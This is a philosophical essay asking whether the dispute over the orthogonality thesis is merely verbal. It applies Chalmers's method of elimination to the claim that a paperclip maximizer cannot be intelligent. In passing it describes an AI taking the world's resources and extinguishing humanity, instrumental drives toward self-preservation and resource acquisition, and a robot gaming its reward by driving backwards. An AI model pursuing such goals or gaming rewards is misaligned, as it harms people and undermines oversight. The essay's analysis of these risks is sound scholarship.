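# Is it a merely verbal dispute whether an optimizer with a foolish goal can be intelligent?

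## What do the two sides say?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including one that people would think pointless. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

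Objectors hold that a machine devoted to a stupid goal would not be truly intelligent, however well it pursued that goal. Defenders hold that a truly intelligent agent could have a stupid goal, because intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. An onlooker may well suspect that the two sides are only using "intelligent" in different senses. Checking this requires knowing what each side has claimed, and objectors in particular have claimed several different things.

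### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom asks his readers to imagine an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to bring about as many paperclips as possible in every part of the universe it could ever affect. The last of these became the stock example, now called the paperclip maximizer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts the story, retells its usual sequel in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making paperclips, and the system uses its ingenuity to increase its own power. It maximizes paperclip production by taking all the world's resources, and humanity dies out.

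A stationery company wants paperclips too, but only as a step towards profit, and it stops making them when they no longer sell. For the company, paperclips are an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. The paperclip maximizer has sensible instrumental goals, such as getting wire, electricity and a knowledge of metallurgy, and would drop any of them if it found a better way to make paperclips. But it has no further reason for wanting the paperclips, and that strikes people as foolish.

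The paperclip maximizer is a goal-indifferent optimizer, an agent that is very good at achieving whatever final goal it has and does not ask whether that goal is worth achieving. The goal need not be foolish. A machine whose goal was to eradicate malaria would also be one if it never asked whether eradicating malaria was a good idea.

Bostrom picked outlandish goals because he thinks people expect human drives in anything clever, since every clever thing they have met is human. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because evolution would have shaped it, and if its species were social, it might care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom adds that it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal such as counting sand than one with human-like values.

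### The thesis and its key word

Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that, in principle, an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have "more or less any final goal".

The hedges in that sentence ("possible", "in principle", "more or less") matter because Bostrom is talking about which agents are logically possible, and he allows some exceptions. A very dim system might not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. An intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. He also does not claim that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing. The thesis alone does not imply anything about how likely a paperclip maximizer is.

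Other defenders claim more. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page he edits with others, last updated in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective. To explain the difference, he imagines aliens offering people enormous wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual trouble estimating how many paperclips each plan would yield and choosing the best one, and they would still remember to eat. Yudkowsky reasons that if a person could do all that for pay, an agent that simply wants paperclips could do it at least as well. He presents this as a descriptive claim about which minds can exist. It implies nothing in favour of paperclips, and he denies that it makes all moralities equally good.

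The dispute depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom stipulates that he will use the word to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher whom Mitchell quotes, uses it in much the same way. Roughly, he counts an entity as intelligent if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived.

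Bostrom also explains why he did not write "rationality". He notes that some philosophers use that word for a "normatively thicker" concept, one that includes judgments about what is good or what someone has reason to do. Derek Parfit, for example, held that certain basic preferences are irrational in themselves. Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit was right, and asks readers to grant only that a person with such a preference need not be unintelligent. He prefers the thinner concept, skill at finding means, because he wants to work out what different kinds of system would do, and that skill bears most directly on the question. A machine that failed every normative test could still have great influence on the world.

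### The objection in its published forms

People who say "a truly intelligent agent would not spend its life making paperclips" could mean three different things. They may be explaining what the word "intelligent" means, predicting how very capable systems will behave, or judging that it is a mistake to want such a thing. Objectors seldom say which they mean, and several switch between them within a paragraph.

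The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote, in a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, that a system pursuing paperclips and oblivious to every other goal is not artificially intelligent but "artificially stupid". On its face, he is declining to call the machine intelligent, which leaves open what it could do. He also predicts that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and put it in charge, but this is a prediction about people, not about what the system could do.

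His longer treatment, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), is harder to place. He argues there that an intelligent system must be able to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because this ability "is intelligence". But earlier in the article he defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal and says that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", which fits Bostrom's view. The two passages fit together if Pinker is thinking of a machine that people built to serve many goals and that fails by serving only one. They fit less well if the machine has only one goal to begin with, since it then has no conflict to resolve. So Pinker, who might seem a typical objector, agrees with the defender about a good deal.

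Cody Holl (2024), in *The content intelligence*, also starts from a definition, taking intelligence to be a system for processing information that can generate other, lower-level systems for processing information. Holl concludes that present-day AI is to some extent intelligent, but says that a machine built to reach a goal that humans assigned is at most "an intelligent tool" and that such a tool could not destroy humanity. The definition alone does not show that a tool is harmless, but Holl adds, as a separate reason for present systems, that people can switch them off.

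Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, mainly makes a prediction about how minds can work. He defines intelligence as the knowledge, heuristics and reasoning abilities that an agent uses to achieve goals. This is close to Bostrom's definition, so the two differ less over the word than over whether a mind could work with its intelligence and values kept apart. Heylighen calls the separation "biologically, psychologically and practically highly unrealistic". He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, and that values pick out what is relevant, which no amount of calculation could do in their place.

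He illustrates the need for this with chess. If a player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, there are about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of play, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more options than chess. In Heylighen's view, an agent that checked every option only for whether it leads to more paperclips would never finish, whereas an agent with many overlapping values can ignore most options from the start. He infers that "Truly intelligent AI agents must be similarly flexible and opportunistic", and that an obsession with one goal would confine a system to a small niche. His case rests mainly on a prediction that could turn out false, that single-minded machines will be bad at getting things done, including making paperclips. This contradicts the strong form of the thesis,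 since Yudkowsky says that the paperclip maximizer need suffer no handicap. The words "truly intelligent" also make the dispute sound partly verbal, and Heylighen does report, with some sympathy, other critics' view that maximizing paperclips can hardly be a sign of intelligence.

Mitchell doubts the defenders' account of how minds come to have goals. Defenders, as she describes them, picture a machine that becomes superintelligent without any goals of its own and then waits for humans to insert some. "Nothing in the current science of psychology or neuroscience supports this possibility", she writes. In people, intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a social setting, and she thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through something like an upbringing. This too is a prediction, and although it counts against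 a programmer's hope of typing in a goal, it does not rule out a machine whose upbringing leaves it with a foolish one. Her evidence also comes from humans, and Bostrom warned that humans are a small cluster among possible minds.

The judgment that some goals are mistaken comes up most openly in informal debate. In a discussion of *a rejection of the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, a sceptical reader asked whether an agent that cared only about making tiny molecular squiggles would question its goals and conclude that making squiggles was unethical. The objector to the thesis answered yes, while "not saying it's definitely true". The objector was predicting that the agent would reflect and change its mind, but also assuming that some final goals are better than others. If none are, no amount of reflection would show the agent that squiggles are not worth making.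 Yudkowsky lists the same view among the positions he rejects, describing it as the belief that an AI built to make paperclips would think its goal over, reject it as stupid, and come to value all sapient life.

Critics commonly argue that a superintelligence could not have a foolish goal. By definition, it would surpass people at every sort of thinking, including thinking about what is worth doing, and people can already see that a universe of paperclips is worthless. Defenders of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can resist this argument at more than one point without denying that some goals really are mistaken. Bostrom himself allows that there may be objective moral facts. He holds that his thesis could survive them, because an agent might be superb at finding means to its ends and yet lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

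One way to tell which point an objector is making is to ask how they would react to a paperclip maximizer that outdid every human scientist, strategist and engineer and kept making paperclips. Pinker's remark in ArtsJournal would stand, since he could still call the machine stupid. Heylighen's forecast would have been wrong. Someone who thinks paperclips are an unworthy final goal could still say that the machine was making a terrible mistake.

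### Misreading an instruction

The objection is often made alongside another complaint about the paperclip story, because both use the word "stupid". This other complaint is that a clever machine would not misunderstand what people told it. Whoever asked for paperclips plainly did not want the oceans turned into them, and any system bright enough to rebuild the planet would see that. Pinker argues this in his Popular Science article. He says the doomsday stories depend on an AI that can work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He considers grasping what a speaker means in context to be part of intelligence.

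Pinker's complaint is about comprehension, while the objector's is about the machine's goal. A machine that misreads an instruction is mistaken about what somebody wanted, but a machine with a foolish final goal may have every fact right. The usual reply to Pinker relies on this difference, holding that a machine can know what people meant without caring about it. A customs officer can know exactly what a smuggler hopes to achieve without sharing the hope. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer might likewise predict "with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think" about right and wrong, and use the predictions only to make more paperclips.

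Two of Mitchell's anecdotes illustrate the reply. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into the furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper. The robot took to driving backwards. It scored well, but the scoring left out what the programmer actually wanted, and he had given the robot no request in words that it could misread. In the other anecdote, Mitchell learned to program on an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When she typed it after an error, the computer tried to work out what she had intended, and surprisingly often it succeeded. Its designers had to give it a way to guess her intention and also make it act on the guess, because a machine could guess what she meant without acting on it.

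The reply shows that understanding does not guarantee obedience, but not that an advanced system would understand people and ignore them. Pinker's point about comprehension matters a good deal if engineers have built a system that acts on what its users mean, and it is a strong objection to stories in which a literal-minded genie ruins everything by accident. But the paperclip maximizer of Bostrom's thesis has paperclips as its final goal, and the example does not depend on how it got that goal.

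### Why the quarrel matters

People care whether a paperclip maximizer counts as intelligent mainly because the orthogonality thesis is a premise in a well-known argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. As Mitchell lays the argument out, Bostrom combines the thesis with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same instrumental goals useful, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. With the further assumption that researchers will soon build a superintelligence, the conclusion is that a powerful machine will compete with people for what they need, whether or not its goal has anything to do with them.

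In that argument, the thesis counters the hope that a machine much cleverer than people would also be wise enough to want good things. Yudkowsky explains what is at stake by saying that it is possible to build a nice AI, and also possible to try and fail, in which case the machine "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". If a sufficiently intelligent agent could not keep a foolish goal, engineers who gave a machine the wrong goals could count on the machine to correct those goals.

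Pinker, Heylighen and Holl all raise their doubts while arguing that fears of this kind are exaggerated. Heylighen thinks people can dismiss the scenario of a selfish AI overpowering humanity, and should worry instead about whether AI systems apply ethical values sensibly while helping their users. Mitchell is more guarded. She holds that nobody can even define the problem without a better account of what intelligence is and how far it can be separated from the rest of a mind. Yudkowsky thinks at least one form of the objection has no bearing on the danger. If a machine has the cognitive power to build structures around stars, he writes, a definition of intelligence "contrived to exclude paperclip maximization" does not change what the machine can do.

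## How can one tell that a dispute is merely verbal?

People sometimes argue over a sentence although they agree about everything it describes. A well-known example comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks quickly round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves just as fast, so that the trunk always stays between them. Some people are arguing about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James told them that the answer depends on what they mean by "going round". If they mean that the man is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, he does go round it. If they mean that he is first in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him throughout. James concluded, "Make the distinction, and there is no occasion for any farther dispute."

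A merely verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement about the world that arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means, where nothing else depends on the word. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, treats a dispute's disappearance once the parties settle what the word means as a central mark that it is verbal. Chalmers also warns against dismissing every verbal dispute as merely verbal. A court deciding whether a killing was murder may be settling what "murder" covers, and somebody's liberty depends on the answer. In a Monty Python sketch that Chalmers mentions, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. The two men may just be using "argument" differently, but the customer still wants to know whether he got what he paid for.

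### Definitions, and the cases that break them

It is hard to check whether a dispute "arises wholly from" a disagreement over a word, so philosophers have looked for an easier test. One is to replace the word with each party's own definition of it. If the parties agree about both of the resulting sentences, the dispute was probably verbal. But people can have a verbal dispute over a word that neither can define. Chalmers's example is Ishmael in *Moby-Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while listing the lungs and warm blood by which the naturalist Linnaeus had distinguished it from fish. Ishmael and Linnaeus need not disagree about any whale. Ishmael uses "fish" for animals that look and live like fish, while Linnaeus uses it for a biological kind, and neither needs a definition to do so.

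The two-propositions definition avoids this problem. A proposition is what a sentence states on some occasion, and one sentence can state different propositions for different speakers. The definition counts a dispute as verbal if one party uses a sentence to assert p, the other uses it to deny q, and both agree that p is true and q is false. The squirrel dispute seems to fit this definition. One party asserts that the man passes through the points of the compass, the other denies that he passes from the squirrel's front to its back, and everyone accepts both claims.

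Suppose that both parties mean by "go round" whatever English speakers generally mean by it, as people do with most words, and that English speakers generally mean the compass sense. Then one party asserts what the other denies, and one of them is wrong. Yet they agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, and a good dictionary would end the argument. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) quotes a more everyday case from *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Brendan Balcerak Jackson 2014). Fozzy says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, a native German speaker, says there are far fewer, because he thinks the English "billion" means a million million, as the German "Billion" does. Both are speaking English, so Guido has denied exactly what Fozzy asserted, even though they do not disagree about the size of the population.

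Eli Hirsch, who thinks that many disputes in metaphysics are verbal, proposed a test that works even when speakers defer to common usage. A dispute is verbal if each party would agree that the other's claims were true in the language of a community where everyone talked as the other does. In a community where everyone used "billion" as Guido does, the word would mean a million million. Fozzy could agree that Guido's sentence was true there, so their dispute is verbal by this test.

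Chalmers gives a counterexample to Hirsch's test. Sue has said something false that she believed to be true. One person says that Sue did not lie. Another says that she did, because he assumes that any false statement is a lie, though he would change his mind if he thought about what lying is. His mistake comes from inattention and has nothing to do with deferring to anyone. A whole community that made the same mistake, and would correct it on reflection, would still mean by "lie" what everybody else means, so "Sue lied" would be false in their language too. By Hirsch's test, then, the dispute is not verbal. But the two people agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how much she was to blame, and they disagree only about whether to call it a lie.

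On Chalmers's own account, which covers all these cases, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and their dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. The disagreement about meaning must explain the dispute, not merely cause it. Two people might fall out over a word, become enemies, and then contradict each other about everything, but their later quarrels would not be verbal. A rough check is to ask whether the parties would agree about the sentence if they were reasonable and came to agree about the meaning. Chalmers admits that this check can mislead, since settling the meaning might also put someone in a more agreeable mood.

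He does not offer the account as a strict definition. He relies partly on the peculiar pointlessness of verbal disputes, but a dispute can be pointless without being verbal. For example, nobody has much reason to care whether the number of odd digits among the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is itself odd or even, but a disagreement about it would not be about the meaning of a word.

Cohnitz finds two faults in the account. First, it works best if people have beliefs, perhaps unconscious ones, about what their words mean, and he points to evidence that children use words competently before they can think about meaning. Second, if other people's usage helps determine what Guido's words mean, it may also help determine what he believes about them. Guido and Fozzy would both say that "billion" means billion, so it is hard to say what they disagree about. Cohnitz prefers to compare how each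 speaker would apply the word across a range of possible situations, where Guido and Fozzy obviously differ. Chalmers had foreseen the worry about unconscious beliefs, and his rough check does not require them.

Perhaps no definition of a merely verbal dispute fits every case, but a practical test doesn't require one that does. *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (2015) argues that four plausible principles for telling genuine disagreements from verbal ones cannot all be right. Its example is a dispute over whether Sarai lied in Genesis 12, where she passes for her husband's sister.

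### The method of elimination

Chalmers calls his practical test the method of elimination. He applies it in three steps.

1. Bar the suspect word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. In the vocabulary that remains, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about. Their disagreement over it must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by. If there is none, the original dispute was wholly verbal, unless the parties have simply run out of words.

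Suppose two people disagree about whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted in 1995 of murdering his ex-wife, is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he slashed her neck with a knife. But if two astronomers agree about Pluto's size, orbit and surroundings but disagree about whether it is a planet, they will usually struggle to find anything to disagree about without using the word "planet".

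The remaining disagreement must be part of the original one, so the astronomers' argument about Pluto does not become a real one just because they also disagree about politics. Ideally, the remaining disagreement would explain the original one. Since it can be hard to say which disagreement explains which, Chalmers also offers a counterfactual check. If the parties came to agree that the new sentence was true, they should, if reasonable, also agree that the original sentence was true, and if they came to agree that the new one was false, they should agree that the original was false. The sentence about the knife roughly passes. People who came to agree that Simpson used it would mostly agree that he was a murderer, and people who came to agree that he did not would mostly stop calling him one.

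As it stands, the check is too permissive. To fill out an example of Chalmers's, suppose two people agree that the president of the astronomical society decides what "planet" means. They also agree that one candidate would include Pluto and her only rival would exclude it, but they disagree about which of the two won the election. Settling who won would settle their argument about Pluto, so their disagreement about the election passes the check. But the election affects only what "planet" means, not what Pluto is like, and Chalmers excludes any link that runs entirely through the meaning of the disputed word. In an argument about intelligence, this would exclude a disagreement about whether AI researchers or ordinary speakers have the better claim to the word.

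Even with the exclusion, the check will occasionally find a real disagreement alongside a purely verbal one. Chalmers accepts this because he puts more weight on the negative result. If no sentence survives, the dispute was verbal, apart from the exception in step 3. A surviving sentence is weaker evidence, because it gives the parties something real to discuss but they may not have been discussing it before. If that sentence contains another suspect word, they can bar that word too and repeat the check.

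Yudkowsky gives similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after the party game in which players must describe a thing without using its most obvious labels. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they may not say "sound", one says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, the other says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, and neither has any reason to object to the other's claim. Yudkowsky also recommends the exercise to people thinking alone, and prefers it to trying to define a troublesome word.

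For disputes about what something is, Chalmers has a special form of the method, which he calls the subscript gambit. It replaces the contested word with two new words, one for each party's definition. In his example, one party says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The parties stop using "freedom", call the first ability freedom-1 and the second freedom-2, and ask whether they disagree about either. They may disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, or about whether freedom-1 is what people truly value. In either case they have a real dispute and can now see what it is. But if they agree about everything, their dispute was probably merely verbal. They might agree, for example, that freedom-1 brings a diluted kind of responsibility, and that freedom-2 would be very valuable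 while freedom-1 has some value.

People who reach full agreement in this way sometimes feel that they have missed the main question, whether freedom-1 or freedom-2 *is* freedom. Chalmers replies that they could be asking which of the two fits the way people talk or the concept people ordinarily have, and that linguists and psychologists can study both questions. He thinks nothing else about human choice depends on the answer once the parties agree about all the properties of freedom-1 and freedom-2, including their value.

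He supports this by comparing two questions that normally do not matter. The first is whether the man went round the squirrel. If a prize depended on the answer, people could find it by working out how the phrase "went round" is used. The second is the exact position of one particle. That would matter a great deal if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on it, but studying how people use words would not help to settle it.

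### Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it

The same sentence can give rise to a verbal dispute or a factual one. Two people would be having a factual dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel" if they agreed that he had circled some animal but disagreed about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse.

Whether a dispute is merely verbal can depend on who is having it, as the debate over free will suggests. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human choices. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny it. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson, a compatibilist, and his son Galen Strawson disagree substantively about whether determinism leaves room for moral responsibility. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom also disagree about whether determinism allows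 "free will", but Chalmers thinks they may agree about responsibility. Both could accept that determinism allows some degree of it, though not the degree that would make people deserve to suffer for what they have done. They would then differ only over which degree "free will" requires. Finding that one objector and one defender have a verbal dispute about intelligence would therefore not settle whether other pairs do too.

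Many disputes are only partly verbal. Suppose that Guido, besides getting "billion" wrong, believes that only about five thousand million people are alive. If someone corrected his English, he and Fozzy would find that they still disagree about the population. Agreement can be verbal too. Two people may both say that humans have free will without noticing that they hold different views, because one means freedom-1 and the other freedom-2.

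### When the words run out

The exception in step 3 is easiest to see in ethics. Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about whether an act is right. The Kantian thinks an act is right if it has a certain property related to duty, and the consequentialist thinks it is right if it has a certain property related to results. They agree about which acts have which property. If we bar the word "right" and use "right-1" for the Kantian's property and "right-2" for the consequentialist's, they can still disagree about whether people always ought to do what is right-1. But "ought" here is nearly a synonym of "right", so we bar it too and replace it with "ought-1" and "ought-2". They now agree about which acts people ought-1 to do and which they ought-2 to do, and neither can state what they still disagree about.

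By the method's main rule, this would make the dispute merely verbal. Chalmers thinks that would be a mistake, because the parties may simply lack other words for their disagreement. He compares them with speakers of a language whose only descriptive word is "tall". If someone barred that word, they could not state any disagreement about people's heights, but the disagreement would still be real. Chalmers says that the Kantian and the consequentialist have reached bedrock, meaning that they really disagree over a concept so basic that nobody can restate the disagreement in more basic words. He thinks that disputes about whether mice are conscious and some disputes about what exists may be bedrock too.

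Chalmers thinks it is rarely plausible to call a dispute bedrock when it looks verbal. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine, size and use but still disagree about whether it is a car, they are disagreeing about the word "car". He has no sure way of recognising bedrock, but he lists some signs. A basic concept keeps turning up when people try to explain other concepts, and is itself hard to explain. People search for a long time and find no underlying disagreement. An open-question argument sometimes helps too. However fully somebody describes an act without moral words, it still seems to make sense to ask whether one ought to do it, which suggests that "ought" is not short for any such description.

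These signs are fallible, and Chalmers expects people to contest almost every verdict. Some moral subjectivists think that moral disputes between people who agree on all the other facts are verbal, because the answer depends on whose preferences they are talking about. Other philosophers might see concepts as a web in which none is more basic than the rest. Chalmers says he has no conclusive argument against this view. But someone who accepts it can still hold that moral words as a family are indispensable for stating moral disputes, which is enough to show that those disputes are not verbal.

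### Criticisms of the method

In *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, Inga Vermeulen (2018) argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which rely on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some cases, because what matters is what each speaker was trying to convey. Elisabetta Sassarini (2025) discusses one of Vermeulen's examples in an Oxford thesis, *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*. Someone says that there is a hippopotamus in the fridge, meaning to say that there is an orange in it, and a listener replies that there is no hippopotamus. The listener has not denied anything the speaker meant to convey. Sassarini doubts that Vermeulen's theory is simpler, since other people's usage may help to determine what a speaker intends to convey, just as it helps to determine what the speaker's words mean. Vermeulen's advice is still useful for disputes about "intelligent". A person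 who calls a machine stupid may be trying to convey contempt for its goal, and one should then apply Chalmers's method to that and not to the dictionary meaning of "stupid".

Balcerak Jackson regards mere verbalness as a defect in a conversation. As Sassarini explains his view, the parties to a merely verbal dispute are not trying to answer the same question. For example, a stranger asks Gonzo and Kermit where she can buy books on metaphysics, a word that many Americans use for the study of past lives and out-of-body experiences. Gonzo names a shop downtown, and Kermit says that it has no such books. They agree about what the shop stocks but understand the stranger's question differently. Sassarini objects that a common question is usually easy to find. A fisherman and a biologist who argue about whales are both trying to say whether whales are fish. Her objection seems right for whales,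 but asking the parties what question they are answering is still a good first step in a dispute about "intelligent", because people who deny that an optimizer with a foolish goal can be intelligent seldom make clear whether they are predicting what a machine would do or judging its goal.

C. S. I. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, proposes that in a merely verbal dispute the parties sincerely seem to be disputing but do not disagree about the subject, and only appear to because they use some language differently. Cohnitz agrees that sincerity matters, because Chalmers's definition would count two actors performing an argument in a play as having a verbal dispute. He adds that the parties themselves must feel that they disagree. These requirements make little difference to the published arguments over paperclip maximizers, since nobody has suggested that Pinker or Heylighen was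 insincere.

The subscript test also has critics. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that Chalmers offers no theory of what keeps people on the same topic when they change their words, and that he assumes they control what their words mean. The chapter criticizes the gambit as a way of redesigning concepts, which is a more demanding use than testing for verbal disputes. Still, a writer cannot stop readers from hearing the ordinary word in "intelligence-1", and they may carry its old associations into the new argument. In her doctoral thesis, *Words Matter*, Vermeulen (2013) also finds shortcomings in the method of elimination. She recommends revising a troublesome word to suit the aims of the inquiry. Whether "intelligent" should be revised is a separate question.

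Sassarini's own criticism is more radical. The fisherman and the biologist agree that whales are warm-blooded and have lungs, and Chalmers would conclude that they disagree about the word "fish". Sassarini thinks that they may disagree about what it is to be a fish, in which case they should ask which classification gives the better biology. She gives the example of polar bears and brown bears, which may have diverged about 500,000 years ago but can still have fertile young together. Whether they are one species seems to depend on whether biologists should give priority to ancestry or to interbreeding, and she thinks one choice might be objectively better. An objector to the orthogonality thesis could likewise insist that the argument about paperclips is about what intelligence is, and that nobody can settle it by distinguishing two definitions of the word.

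Chalmers can accept much of this. People can ask whether ancestry explains more about animals than interbreeding does without using the word "species", so the method of elimination would find that question. He gives the example of disputes about which of two properties can play a certain role in a theory. Applied to intelligence, the question would be whether intelligence-1 or intelligence-2 explains more about how minds work, which is certainly a real question. Chalmers and Sassarini disagree only about cases where the parties agree on all the explanatory merits and still want to know which candidate is *really* a fish. Sassarini grants that if the candidates serve theory equally well, there may be no mind-independent answer, though she thinks people could still disagree about it, as they do about the best Italian dish.

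She also argues that a dispute need not be idle just because both sides agree, in one sense, on all the facts. Jack and Jill see someone in the distance, and Jack says that it is John while Jill says that it is not. If it is John, then on some theories of meaning "That's John" expresses the same proposition as "John is John", which neither of them doubts, yet their dispute is not idle. But Jack and Jill could also disagree without using the name, for example about whether the person is the one who came to dinner last week. The fisherman and the biologist have no such sentence to disagree about, so the example does not show that their dispute is worth having.

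Cohnitz's criticism of Chalmers's appeal to bedrock could do the most to unsettle the dispute over "intelligent". He thinks Chalmers makes it too easy for philosophers to claim that their disputes are real. Their questions tend to involve very basic concepts, so they will often run out of words for restating a dispute and can then make that claim. Cohnitz adapts an example from Chalmers's earlier work. Two apples lie on a bare table. Humans say that there are two objects on it, and Martians say there are three, because they count the pair as an object as well. They might try to settle the matter by talking about h-objects and m-objects, but the humans might still insist that the third thing does not really exist, and the Martians that it does. Chalmers could call that bedrock. Cohnitz suspects that the two species have different basic concepts of existence and are talking past each other,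 without any words that would let them find out. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, which is not merely verbal, since no simple distinction will clear it up, but is not about the table either.

If the parties to an argument about paperclips stop saying "intelligent", they may end up asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, and "worth" is about as basic as "ought". If the objector and the defender have different basic concepts of worth, their disagreement will look real, and replacing "worth" with new words will not expose the misunderstanding. Chalmers answers that people can share a basic concept and still apply it very differently. One community might say that flies are conscious and another that only humans are, and both might have the same concept of consciousness. On that view, even very different opinions about the worth of paperclips would not be evidence of different concepts.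 Cohnitz accepts that the method of elimination cannot establish that a dispute of this kind is only conceptual, and that anyone who thinks it is needs independent evidence.

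## What is left when the word "intelligent" is removed?

The sentence to test is "A truly intelligent agent could not have making paperclips as its final goal", which the objector asserts and the defender denies. Under Chalmers's method of elimination, neither side may use the contested word or any word that both would accept as a substitute, so "clever", "smart" and "bright" are barred along with "intelligent". "Truly" is barred too, because here it only signals that some agents that look intelligent will not count.

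The remaining phrase, "could not", is also ambiguous. A bachelor could not be married, because of what "bachelor" means. A snail could not cross the Sahara, because it would die on the way. A guest could not wear a swimsuit to a funeral, although nothing would physically stop him. The objector might mean any of these, so two people can misunderstand each other about paperclips even if they mean the same thing by "intelligent".

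### Two words in place of one

The subscript test puts two new words where "intelligence" was. Intelligence-1 is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, the sense that Bostrom stipulated. Intelligence-2 is intelligence-1 together with the ability to judge whether final goals are worth pursuing and the disposition to change them accordingly. The objector's sentence becomes two sentences:

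- An agent with very high intelligence-1 could not have making paperclips as its final goal.
- An agent with very high intelligence-2 could not have making paperclips as its final goal.

The defender rejects the sentence about intelligence-1 because it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. The sentence about intelligence-2 is much easier to accept. If paperclips are not worth pursuing, an agent that can see this and changes its goals to match will not go on making them for their own sake. It might start with that goal and need time to reconsider, so "could not" should be "could not for long". Some defenders think that no final goal is more worth pursuing than any other. They can still accept the sentence as a conditional, just as someone who does not believe in ghosts can accept that a perfect ghost-hunter would find any ghost in the house.

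Once they have the two words, both sides can agree about a good deal more:

- Nothing in the definition of intelligence-1 requires an agent to examine its final goals.
- A paperclip maximizer that never asks whether paperclips are worth making lacks intelligence-2, however many factories it runs.
- An agent could have half of what intelligence-2 adds. It might see that its goal is worthless and carry on regardless, as some addicts do.
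- Most people would think a person who put great gifts into a lifetime of hoarding paperclips both clever and foolish.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ran a similar test on the argument that AI could destroy humanity. They mark "intelligence" with an "i" where it means instrumental intelligence, which is close to intelligence-1, and with a "g" where it means general intelligence, the kind people have. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but they think extending it to general intelligence would need substantial new arguments, because people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision. They see no reason why a system with general superintelligence, which would greatly outdo people in nearly every kind of thinking, could not or would not do the same.

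General intelligence is not just another name for intelligence-2, because its definition does not mention dropping worthless goals. Müller and Cannon infer that part from how people behave, so a defender can grant the definition and dispute the inference, as Häggström (2021) does in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He cannot think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he counts all of it as instrumental. He also expects that a superintelligent machine would rarely or never give up its final goal, except in special cases such as a threat from a stronger machine. Whether ethical reflection counts as "instrumental" may be a verbal question, but whether a machine that out-thinks people in every field would change its goals is a factual question about machines.

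Häggström also points out a difficulty with the phrase "ability to judge". He imagines that something prompts a paperclip maximizer to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. The machine needs a criterion for "better". Because its goal is still paperclips, it asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and in most situations the answer is its current goal. In a sense, the machine has judged its final goal and approved of it. The objector must mean a standard that does not come from the goal under review. Defenders may doubt that such a standard exists, but they can agree that intelligence-2 requires one.

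### Four claims that can do without the word

An objector and a defender who may not say "intelligent" could still disagree about any of four claims:

- The possibility claim: an agent far better than any human at prediction, planning and finding means could have making paperclips as its final goal.
- The correction claim: in practice, systems that become that good will come to judge their final goals, and will drop a goal such as making paperclips.
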